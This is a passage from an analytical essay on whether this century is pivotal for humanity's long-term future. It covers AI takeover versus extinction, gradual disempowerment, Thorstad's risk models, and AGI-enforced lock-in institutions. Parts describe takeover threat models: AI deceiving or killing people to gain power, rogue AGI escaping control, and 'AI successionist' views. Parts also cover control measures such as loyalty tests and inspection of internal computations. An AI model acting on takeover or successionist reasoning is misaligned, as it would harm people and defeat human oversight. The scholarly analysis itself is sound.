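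Variance can also fall without anyone deciding anything. If physicists proved that nobody could ever travel between the stars, the range of possible futures would shrink, but that would not make the century of the proof pivotal. MacAskill therefore looks for effects that could easily have gone the other way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse.

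Bostrom suggested the opposing view, that likely futures may fall quite sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. On this view, survival almost entirely determines how good the long-run future is, as in the version of the example with a standard deviation of 10. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls the view Dichotomy and examines several ways to defend it.

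One defence is that people with enormous wealth soon run out of selfish uses for it, so even a weak wish to do good would determine how they use almost all of it. Forethought replies that they may spend it on a mistaken morality, for example by building endless temples to a favoured god. Another defence is that there is a limit to how good the future can be, and a happy society of a hundred billion people is already close to it. But if there is no comparable limit to how bad the future can be, futures in which humanity survives but there is vast suffering would still be far worse than the good ones.

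The case of an immortal dictator is harder to reconcile with Dichotomy. Such a regime could be anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted, and a dictator who learned what was good might not care. Different groups might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly, so that the whole would have middling value. Forethought doesn't show how likely these futures are, but Dichotomy holds only if almost all of them are unlikely, which is a lot to assume.

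How good the future is if humanity survives can matter more than survival itself. In his series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it does, the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk would then add 2% of the best future's value, whereas making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72%, or 36 times as much. He says these figures are close to his own views. However, they measure only the room for improvement, and he concedes that improving the futures in which humanity survives may be much harder than preventing disasters.

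Forethought also gives a case in which the two aims conflict. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. The future's expected value is 95% of its full value with the government and 99% without it, so anyone who looked only at the peak in extinction risk would choose the worse option.

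### What might replace humanity

The example gave extinction a value of zero with no variance, which assumes that nothing important could happen afterwards. MacAskill doubts this. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop intelligence, culture and technology and rebuild civilisation. There would be hundreds of millions of years for this to happen before the Earth became uninhabitable. If no species did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

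If both chances are one half, our region would have only a one-in-four chance of staying empty. Preventing human extinction would then usually change who lives here rather than whether anyone does. MacAskill estimates that if the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears.

Both probabilities are very uncertain. MacAskill warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. A virus that infected only humans would spare other mammals, but an environmental disaster that reached every human refuge would probably kill many of those mammals too. Only one species on Earth is known to have built a technological civilisation, so there is little evidence that another would.

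Still, even a moderate chance that another civilisation replaces humanity changes the result. Suppose extinction leaves the region empty with probability 0.25, and otherwise leads to a civilisation with the same mean and standard deviation as human survival. The variance left after extinction is then about 1,669, slightly more than the 1,619 at the start, so extinction would not settle the region's long-run future. Learning which of the three branches occurs removes only about 9% of the variance on average.

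A defender of the original claim can reply that V should count only what civilisation descended from humans achieves. Extinction then fixes V at zero, whatever evolves or arrives later. But for someone who cares about value wherever it occurs, humanity's survival still matters less if others would have used the same stars about as well.

Surviving this century also does not rule out extinction in a later one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes avoiding extinction during a fixed period from avoiding it in the long run. Futures in which humanity survives this century therefore differ partly in whether it dies out later, and the chance that it does is large unless the risk falls.

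### Why a takeover differs from extinction

An AI takeover would probably leave a growing civilisation behind, even if it killed every human. MacAskill adds that this civilisation would plausibly keep aliens from settling the region, so the chances of replacement matter much less.

Setting aside the chance that another civilisation would replace ours, extinction is bad for the long term if a future with civilisation is better than an empty one. A takeover is bad for the long term only if the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one, so calling it bad in this sense requires a judgement about the AI systems' values. The deaths of billions of people would be terrible on any view and are a separate reason to prevent a takeover, but they would not by themselves make this century more important than all later ones.

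MacAskill argues that because an AI takeover differs from extinction, people who believe only extinction has predictable effects on the very distant future have no long-term case for preventing a takeover. If they answer that AI rule would predictably be worse than human rule, they concede that the quality of a civilisation can be predicted and can last. They then need a reason for refusing to compare, say, American with Chinese dominance. They could say that human-run futures are far more like one another than like an AI-run one, but MacAskill replies that human-run futures probably still vary dramatically in value.

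*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the EA Forum, challenges the low value that most people give to AI-run futures. It argues that under total utilitarianism, which counts everyone's well-being equally and adds it up, it doesn't matter in itself whether AI systems share human preferences. If they are conscious and get what they want, their lives have value, even if what they want is paperclips. The post adds that developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so even misaligned systems may pick up recognisably human ideas about what matters. Most humans aren't utilitarians either, and might spend their wealth mainly on comfort for themselves and their families.

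The post quotes Christiano, who is less hopeful. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations is as accurate as comparing them to children, and imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

The post's best point is that it is easy to compare an ordinary AI civilisation with an ideal human one. A fair comparison would narrow the gap between 10 and 50 in the example. But systems that take over are not a random sample of AI systems, and deceiving or killing people to gain power is evidence about a system's values. MacAskill makes a similar point about human dictators, who are more likely than other people to be sadistic or psychopathic. This is a reason to expect less from an AI-run future that begins with a violent seizure of power than from one that begins peacefully.

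Some people would welcome a peaceful handover to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes "AI successionists", who are open to digital beings replacing humanity, although some explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction. If their views spread, humans might give up control willingly, and people would disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

### Would a takeover end the variance?

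The example assumed that AI-run futures have a standard deviation of only 10. This fits a takeover by a single system with fixed goals that people already understand. If people knew that a takeover would happen but not which system would win or what its goals would be, the future would be much more uncertain. With a standard deviation of 40, a takeover would leave a variance of 1,600, as much as human survival does.

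Several AI systems with different goals would not necessarily make the future harder to predict. If one defeated the rest, the future would depend heavily on which one won. If a hundred divided resources equally, good and bad uses would partly cancel out. If the value each system produced per unit of resources were independent, with a standard deviation of 40, the standard deviation of the overall average would be 4. Systems that came from similar training would probably share many faults, so less would cancel in practice.

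The systems might also change after taking over. A reader commenting on MacAskill's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that because no message travels faster than light, settlements around different stars could not stay in close enough contact to avoid changing in different directions. A central authority would be too far away to correct them quickly. Distance would matter less if every settlement carried an exact copy of the same goals and could check itself against that copy, so the objection depends on whether the systems' values would drift.

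If the AI systems' values could change greatly, some futures might turn out well. A takeover could then permanently end human influence without settling how good the future would be.

### Slow catastrophes and the date of the peak

The discussion so far has treated extinction and takeover as events that happen at a particular time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive picture, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its potential. She finds this picture in Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In her alternative, the accumulative picture, many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

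The two pictures also differ in mechanism. In the decisive one, a superintelligence steers every important system towards its own goal. In the accumulative one, many lesser AI systems affect different parts of society, and damage in one part spreads to others. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. Convincing fakes make it almost impossible to tell what is true, criminals exploit household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and trading algorithms destabilise markets. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once.

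The last step in any scenario of this kind, from a collapse to a settled long-run future, is the hardest. A collapse would probably leave survivors, and if they rebuilt, the long-run future would still be open.

Gradual disempowerment avoids this difficulty because it does not require a collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the version by Kulveit and colleagues. In this version, AI replaces human workers, AI-generated material reshapes culture, and governments run by AI stop depending on their citizens. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process becomes effectively irreversible. The result resembles a takeover but has no identifiable date.

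A slow catastrophe can become unavoidable well before it happens. If governments handed their main decisions to AI systems in 2060, lost the ability to take them back in 2090, and suffered a final collapse in 2150, a record of per-century risk would put the catastrophe in the twenty-second century, although people in the twenty-first made the choice that led to it.

A danger that lasts for centuries also weakens the case for a peak. Suppose a 20% total risk is spread evenly over five centuries, at about 4.4% in each. Humanity's chance of getting through is still 80%, the same as if all the risk fell in this century. But removing this century's share raises that chance only to about 84%, whereas removing a single 20% peak would raise it to 100%. Kasirzadeh's scenario reaches its crisis by 2035, so the danger still falls within this century, even though the moment of catastrophe is less distinct.

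Slow loss of control may also escape notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small decreases in human control until they had already ceded authority. Forecasters can also miss it. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on Kasirzadeh to argue that a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne needs to include more of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities has a similar gap, because it requires misaligned systems that seek power, which the accumulative path does not need.

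Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened by AI may organise, vote, protest or refuse to use it, so the path could branch, reverse or suddenly jump. He suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. His objection is a good reason to doubt that a slow decline would run smoothly to its end.

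But strikes work only while employers need workers, and withholding taxes or military service works only while governments depend on them. If AI removes that dependence, resistance will weaken as the process continues. The early decades would then be the best time to reverse it, even if the final collapse came much later or never came.

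## How much does the argument depend on risk falling afterward?

Suppose people cut this century's extinction risk from 20% to 18%. The benefit depends on how long humanity would then last, and so on the risk in every later century. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calculated the benefit under several assumptions about later risk and found it modest unless risk soon falls very far. He also found that believing risk to be high often weakens the case for reducing it.

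He built on a model from an unpublished note by Ord, which Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, had already extended. (Thorstad cites Sittler under the name Thomas Adamczewski.)

### The Simple Model

In the Simple Model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r. The model's third assumption is that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. This leaves out takeovers that humans survive and any civilisation that might replace ours.

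Humanity's chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

To check the sum, call the part in square brackets S. If humanity survives this century, it gains one century and then faces the same prospects again, so S = (1 − r)(1 + S), which gives S = (1 − r)/r. The whole future is therefore worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

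Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave all later risk as it was. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth this century plus everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The benefit is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

If risk is the same in every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 18% adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, while cutting it from 2% to 1.8% adds a fifth of a point to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries. Either cut is worth a tenth of a century. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century.

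The pessimist's case is weaker still if we compare cuts of equal size in percentage points, which one might prefer because halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. In the Simple Model, removing one percentage point of risk is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%. Sittler prefers to compare proportional cuts, because each point becomes harder to remove when few remain. In a note Sittler quotes, Ord finds "no sweet spot" between a high risk, which leaves little future to save, and a low one, which leaves little risk to remove. Ord adds that halving this century's risk, which is worth half a century in the model, might mean giving up new technologies or living under much heavier surveillance.

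Perhaps people today could also reduce later risks, for example by founding institutions that last. If they removed all risk for the next ten centuries, they would gain ten centuries. If they cut it by a fraction f in every century forever, they would gain v/r × f/(1 − f). If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Even an institution that permanently prevented nine-tenths of all extinction risk would leave humanity with a 2% risk every century, so humanity could expect to last only about 5,000 years.

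### If later centuries are worth more

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may be alive and their lives may be better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth in value. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one with linear growth, a hundred times as much with quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much with cubic growth. Value might grow cubically if a civilisation spread through space in all directions at a constant speed, because the volume it settled would increase with the cube of time.

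As before, the cut adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Surviving is now worth v/r² with linear growth and v(2 − r)/r³ with quadratic growth, so the benefit is fv/r with linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one. The cubic figures come from an appendix to *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper.

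| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

Growth makes cutting risk more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds the most value when risk is low. With quadratic growth, the same proportional cut is worth about 11,000 times as much if the risk is 0.2% as it is if the risk is 20%. Thorstad concludes that growth isn't enough to give reducing extinction risk astronomical value if the risk is high.

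I think this conclusion is too strong, because it depends on growth being slow at first. Suppose that after five centuries each century becomes a million times as valuable as this one and stays that way. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 33,000 present centuries, even if the risk remains 20% per century forever. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, models value that rises steeply and then levels off. In one case, the risk is constant except that an intervention lowers it by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The intervention is worth about four hours of the world as it is now if value never grows, and 180 years if value grows steeply to a high ceiling.

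Such growth may not happen. In later work, Thorstad points out that many demographers expect the human population to shrink. If fertility settled at 1.66 births per woman, then by one projection only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing killed humanity off. He allows that digital minds designed to multiply could behave very differently, so anyone who assumes steep growth probably also has to assume either digital minds or people settling space much faster than demographic trends suggest.

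Steep growth in value also doesn't make this century special. If risk stays at 20% per century and the jump in value is five centuries away, cutting risk by 10% in any one of those centuries raises humanity's chance of reaching the jump by the same amount.

### A short peril followed by safety

To represent the time of perils, Thorstad lets the risk stay at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then fall to r_l forever. By the reasoning of the Simple Model, the future from the start of the safe period is worth

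V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

If humanity survives this century, it has this century's value, whatever it lives to enjoy of the remaining perilous centuries, and a chance of (1 − r)^(N − 1) of reaching safety. Together these are worth

v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r + (1 − r)^(N − 1) V_safe

A cut of f in this century's risk adds fr to the chance of getting all this, so its value is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) V_safe

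The first term is the benefit during the perilous period and can never exceed fv. If cutting the risk has enormous value, that value must come from the second term, the better chance of reaching safety.

Take a risk of 20%, a cut of a tenth and a peril that lasts two centuries. The first term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.036v. The second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016 times V_safe. If post-peril risk is 1% per century, V_safe is 99v and the cut is worth about 1.6 centuries. If it is 0.1%, V_safe is 999v and the cut is worth 16. At 0.01% it is worth 160. (The text of Thorstad's working paper gives 160 centuries for a post-peril risk of 0.1%, and the later version repeats this, but the formula and the tables in both give that figure for 0.01%.)

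The next table gives results for longer perils, again in present centuries. The single-century column uses the same formula.

| Post-peril risk per century | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Every extra century of peril multiplies the second term by 0.8. If the peril lasts fifty centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it, and the cut is worth a tenth of a century in all three rows, as in the Simple Model. *High risk, low reward* compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. That person should spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts only a weekend. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy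 the days that remain.

High risk no longer always weakens the pessimist's case. The second term contains r(1 − r)^(N − 1), which is largest when r = 1/N. If the peril lasts two centuries and post-peril risk is 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth about 20 centuries when the present risk is 2% and 160 when it is 20%. If the peril lasts ten centuries, the benefit is greatest when the risk is 10%, and above that, higher risk makes the cut less valuable. People who expect the AI transition to be very dangerous but over within decades therefore have a consistent position, and their high estimates of risk strengthen their case, provided they are right about what comes afterwards.

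The argument does not require the safe period to last forever. Muñoz Morán models a future with a second perilous period and finds that it reduces the value of cutting risk now by only about a fifth to a quarter. Humanity would probably survive the second period too, so reaching it would still be very valuable. A long series of perilous periods would give results like those for a single long one.

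### How low must post-peril risk be?

A risk of 0.01% per century sounds very safe, but humanity would on average last only about a million years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, it needs a risk that satisfies

(1 − r_l)^10,000,000 = 0.5

Risk would have to fall to about 7 in 100 million per century. That is nearly three million times lower than 20%, and about 1,400 times lower than Ord's estimate for all natural risks together. Ending the danger from AI, war and engineered disease would therefore not be enough. Humanity, or whatever protected it, would also have to deal with asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics far better than anyone can today.

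If risk did fall that far after two perilous centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 230,000 centuries. Thorstad's table stops at 0.01%, though the formula sets no lower limit. In an online comment on the argument, Xu objects to treating 0.01% as a low risk. Xu expects people to devote more of their resources to survival as they become richer and more capable, until extra safety is no longer worth the resources it takes. This is a reason to think risk could fall well below 0.01%, but it doesn't show that it will.

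Risk must also stay low after it falls. If humanity wants its risk to average one in a million per century, a single century at one in ten uses up the total risk allowed over 100,000 centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes keeping risk low as a coordination problem between generations. Each generation makes most of the sacrifices its own caution requires but bears only a tiny part of the loss if humanity dies out, and no generation can punish a later one for being careless.

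Risk doesn't have to fall as far if the future is large as well as long. Thorstad discusses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. After that, in the model, humanity starts to settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending on survival does more good if later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. If each new colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, as Thorstad then supposes, the threshold drops to about 0.15%. Both figures are thousands of times higher than 7 in 100 million, but still much lower than the risk that pessimists see today.

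### Two mistakes about risk over time

Thorstad argues that well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction leave out later risks. The first mistake he describes is treating a cut in one century's risk as a cut in the risk for all time.

His example comes from Bostrom, who in 2013 imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives for a hundred years, that makes 10^16 future lives. Bostrom reasoned that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one part in 100 million, is therefore worth at least 100 million lives.

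The multiplication is correct if the reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. But people today mostly affect the risk in their own century. Suppose they lower this century's risk by one in 100 million and every later century carries a 20% risk. Surviving this century is then worth five centuries of a billion lives each, so the expected gain is 50 lives rather than 100 million. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting the full billion years, risk would have to average less than about 2 in a million per century. Even this small reduction in total risk therefore assumes a world that is already extremely safe or soon will be.

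Thorstad is right that the estimate leaves this assumption unstated, but Bostrom doesn't need to be confident that it is true. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that even a small chance of risk falling almost to zero keeps the expected value enormous. With a 1% chance that all risk vanishes after this century, Bostrom's tiny reduction would still be worth about a million lives. The reduction only has to help humanity reach later centuries, not make those centuries safe.

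The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger that remains whatever people do about the threat they are addressing. Thorstad's example is a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017), who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. The table uses one of their three estimates of biological risk, 0.005% to 0.014% per century.

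| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate, with no other extinction risks | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in this century only | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, biological risk cut in this century only | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Preventing biological catastrophe is a better use of money than those charities under the original estimate, but a much worse one under each of the others.

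The same problem affects AI. Ord's estimates of one in six for all existential risk this century and one in ten for AI leave about one in fifteen for everything else. If the total stayed at one in six in every century, the future would be worth five centuries. Permanently eliminating the risk from AI while the rest continued would raise that to fourteen, a gain of just nine. Aligned AI can have the value its supporters claim only if it, or something else, also removes most of the other risks.

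The weak point of this criticism is the 20% risk that Thorstad uses for every later century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie may have been too generous in assuming that humanity would last a million years, but a constant 20% risk means that it would last only about four centuries on average, and that needs a defence too. Sittler explains that the defence would have to show that new dangers will keep appearing, for example from new technologies. If a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, produce most of the risk instead, then a humanity that had survived another thousand centuries would almost certainly have dealt with them, and its risk would be low.

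The mathematics shows how much people assume when they say that preventing extinction this century is worth millions of future centuries, but it does not show that risk will stay high. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* notes that Thorstad, Muñoz Morán and Adamczewski put much more effort into what follows from a time of perils than into whether there is one.

### If risk never falls

If the critics are right and risk stays high, the case for reducing it is still strong, because it threatens people alive today. Cutting a 20% extinction risk by a tenth, to 18%, would save about 160 million of the eight billion people now living, on average. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that spending $5,000 on bed nets can save a life from malaria. At that rate, an $800 billion program that achieved this cut would save as many lives per dollar as bed nets, without counting anyone not yet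 born.

The case holds even at much lower estimates of the risk. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and cutting that by a tenth would save about three million people on average. At GiveWell's cost per life saved, that would justify spending $15 billion. The later in the century a catastrophe would come, the more these figures overstate the benefit, because more of the people alive today will have died of other causes. The spending would also be justified only if someone knew how to use the money effectively.

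Thorstad accepts in *High risk, low reward* that benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some of this work, and sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. For these benefits, higher risk makes the work more valuable, as most people expect, because if the risk is ten times higher, the same proportional cut saves ten times as many living people. But people in any equally dangerous century would have the same reason to protect their own generation.

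## How could aligned superintelligence bring risk down and keep it down?

This century can be pivotal only if existential risk later falls by a factor of thousands or even millions, and then stays low. In a September 2022 comment on the EA Forum essay *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman predicted that if civilisation survives, the risk of catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. The essay, by contrast, puts humanity's expected future at only about another 8,200 years, arguing that old dangers linger, new ones keep appearing and dangerous technology becomes easier to obtain.

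### Shulman's seven reasons

His list begins with natural disasters. A far richer civilisation could store years of food and deflect asteroids. Ord puts all natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Removing it would barely change today's total risk, but humanity could not expect to last a billion years if it remained.

Shulman expects biological threats to become manageable too. An engineered disease could do the most harm by spreading widely before anyone noticed it. Cheap sensors everywhere could detect it early, and barriers and sterilisation could then keep it from reaching people, even before there was a vaccine.

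Nuclear war threatens humanity mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. Countries that stayed out of the war would survive the winter if they could produce food without much sunlight. Recovery would also be easier if people could make most goods locally, since a modern factory needs parts from many countries and may be useless if a few of those countries collapse. Shulman expects industry to become more like software, so that survivors with the designs and a few machines could rebuild the rest. Space colonies would also protect against any disaster confined to one place.

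These changes would make people harder to kill, but an intelligent enemy could look for ways around them. Shulman's two remaining reasons concern stopping such enemies. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and advanced technology would let societies keep a policy in place for extremely long periods. For example, states could agree never to fight with weapons of mass destruction and leave enforcement to AI systems they had built and inspected together. A treaty today can fail because each side suspects the other of cheating or because a new government withdraws, but these AI systems would enforce the treaty rather than obey any government.

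Another reader of the essay doubted that aligned AI could defeat misaligned AI more than 99.9% of the time, and thought attacks by misaligned AI alone might carry an extinction risk of 1–5% per century. Shulman answered that aligned systems would have a lasting advantage if they spread first. He estimated that the Solar System has enough resources to support trillions of AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems that can do whatever a human can) for every person alive. An AI that escaped control today could grow explosively by taking over those unused resources. If aligned AGIs were already using them, they would vastly outnumber a rogue system, and AI police could detect it or stop anyone from releasing it.

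Setting aside the possibility that our universe is a simulation someone might switch off, Shulman put the remaining risk at about 1 in a million per century, roughly the chance he gives of meeting an alien civilisation. At that level, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 69 million years. If this followed two centuries with 20% risk each, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000 centuries like this one, compared with 160 if risk fell only to 0.01% per century. But Shulman gives no calculation for his figure, and outnumbering rogue AGIs helps only if the trillions of others are aligned and remain so.

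### How an institution could keep its goal

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the fullest case that a policy could last so long. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but they don't assume superintelligence.

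The institution needs a record of its goal that it can use to settle questions nobody foresaw. Written documents are poorly suited to this. The Bible, for example, still influences the world, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they think about technologies they never imagined. An AGI could discuss the goal with the founders at length, including many difficult cases, and the institution could then store the AGI's whole mind.

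Digital error correction would keep the record from decaying. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority value. If each copy of a bit, a single 0 or 1, has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of eleven about once in 2 billion. The system rewrites any copy that differs from the majority, so errors don't build up. Modern codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage. Engineers can protect calculations similarly, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A protected calculation of w steps needs a number of operations proportional to w log w, which stays practical even when w is enormous.

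This arithmetic assumes the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so the institution would also spread copies across the Earth, and eventually space, and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then erase the goal.

A harder problem is that an AI system's aims can change even when every bit is correct, so error correction can't prevent the change. To enforce a treaty for a million years, a system has to learn about new weapons and circumstances, and what it learns might change its aims. This could happen if an AI system's values are mixed up with its habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be.

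Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest checking experienced systems against stored originals. For a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. It could give several copies the facts in different orders and treat any disagreement as a warning. Forethought compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

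For routine work, the institution could often reset its systems to a thoroughly tested state. If an AI engineer needed years of experience, copies that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise it and would have to approve every design. Other systems could test the engineer's loyalty in simulated emergencies and examine its internal computations for signs of bad intentions. If an argument reliably changed the values of systems that heard it, a cautious institution could keep its systems from hearing it. At the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

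### Defending the institution

The institution must also survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues consider a case in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and let it defend itself. AI systems would do all the work it depended on, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to cooperate.

They compare this with how states have failed before. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Other regimes changed when a leader died, when new technology favoured different values, or when soldiers joined a coup. A worldwide institution would have no foreign rivals, its AI officials would not age, and loyal AI soldiers would not join a coup. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust, and machines could survive that on nuclear power.

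Finnveden and colleagues regard their arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less certain that people can build AI that faithfully pursues a chosen goal without ever drifting, since they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by giving up growth and change altogether. Leaving aside the chance of meeting stronger aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They give this at least a 20% probability.

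These claims concern what people could build if they tried. Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly whether anyone will. They argue that a society made very rich by AGI could easily afford stability and could add to it gradually. Leaders might also want stability for their own protection, because AI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that several happened within one lifetime. Getting rival powers to agree seems to them a larger obstacle than the cost. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution, let alone one devoted to preventing existential catastrophe.

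### Why a single power could end the races

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. If it were an AGI whose values stayed the same, those values would be locked in by Riedel's definition in *What is lock-in?*. A singleton could come from an agreement among states, or from the first superintelligence if that system gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

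A race to build AI is dangerous because a developer that takes time to be careful can lose. Two companies might both prefer that everyone spend another year testing their systems, but a company that waits alone may let its rival take control, so both release early. A singleton would have no rival to beat. It could spend a century on tests and forbid anyone else to build a system that might threaten it. States could not fight a world war if they no longer had independent armies. Bostrom argues that a world with many independent powers may be unable to solve such problems, which he considers a reason to want a good singleton. He adds that singletons can also be bad or neutral.

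However, a singleton would come too late to prevent the race that creates it. If the winner will control the world forever, competitors have more reason to hurry and to attack one another before anyone wins. The prospect of a singleton could therefore make this century more dangerous, even though a singleton would make later ones safer.

A treaty might bring some of the same safety without putting one country or company in charge. Forethought describes two countries that design all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, and inspect each other's systems to confirm it. They could remain independent in everything the treaty didn't cover. The inspections would require much better methods of reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings. It is also unclear whether peace could last without a dominant power.

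### When there is nothing dangerous left to invent

Thorstad objects that advancing technology should keep risk high. One answer is that civilisation may eventually invent every major technology, a point Bostrom calls technological maturity. After that, there would be no new kinds of weapon left to invent.

Suppose twenty dangerous inventions remain, and each has a 1% chance of ending humanity when it arrives. Humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving them all. If one arrives per century, the risk is 1% per century for two thousand years. If AI speeds up research so much that all twenty arrive this century, the risk this century is about 18%, and this source of danger disappears afterwards. Faster research would create a peak by bringing later dangers forward. The total risk could also rise, because people would have less time to prepare for each invention.

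If invention ended, people would still know how to build nuclear weapons and engineer viruses. But no new kinds of weapon would appear, so those enforcing a ban could study every kind that was possible. The end of invention would therefore make a lasting enforcer's job easier, and the enforcer could control the dangers that remained, unless some weapon could defeat any defence.

Technological progress may never end. Finnveden and colleagues need only the weaker claim that inventions which could greatly shift the balance of power will run out. They also think a dominant institution with unlimited loyal AI workers could remain in control even before then. Such an institution could choose to stop research, but it might then never develop the defences it needed. If it stopped before people could settle other planets, everyone would die when the ageing Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

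### Stability is not the same as safety

Finnveden and colleagues argue that many different goals could last. Their examples include making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, honouring a particular religion, and doing whatever some group of people would have wanted. Only the ban on weapons is directly about preventing catastrophe. They also imagine libertarians who permanently forbid interference with individual freedom. Such a society might be stable and pleasant to live in, but it could leave people free to build a weapon that killed everyone.

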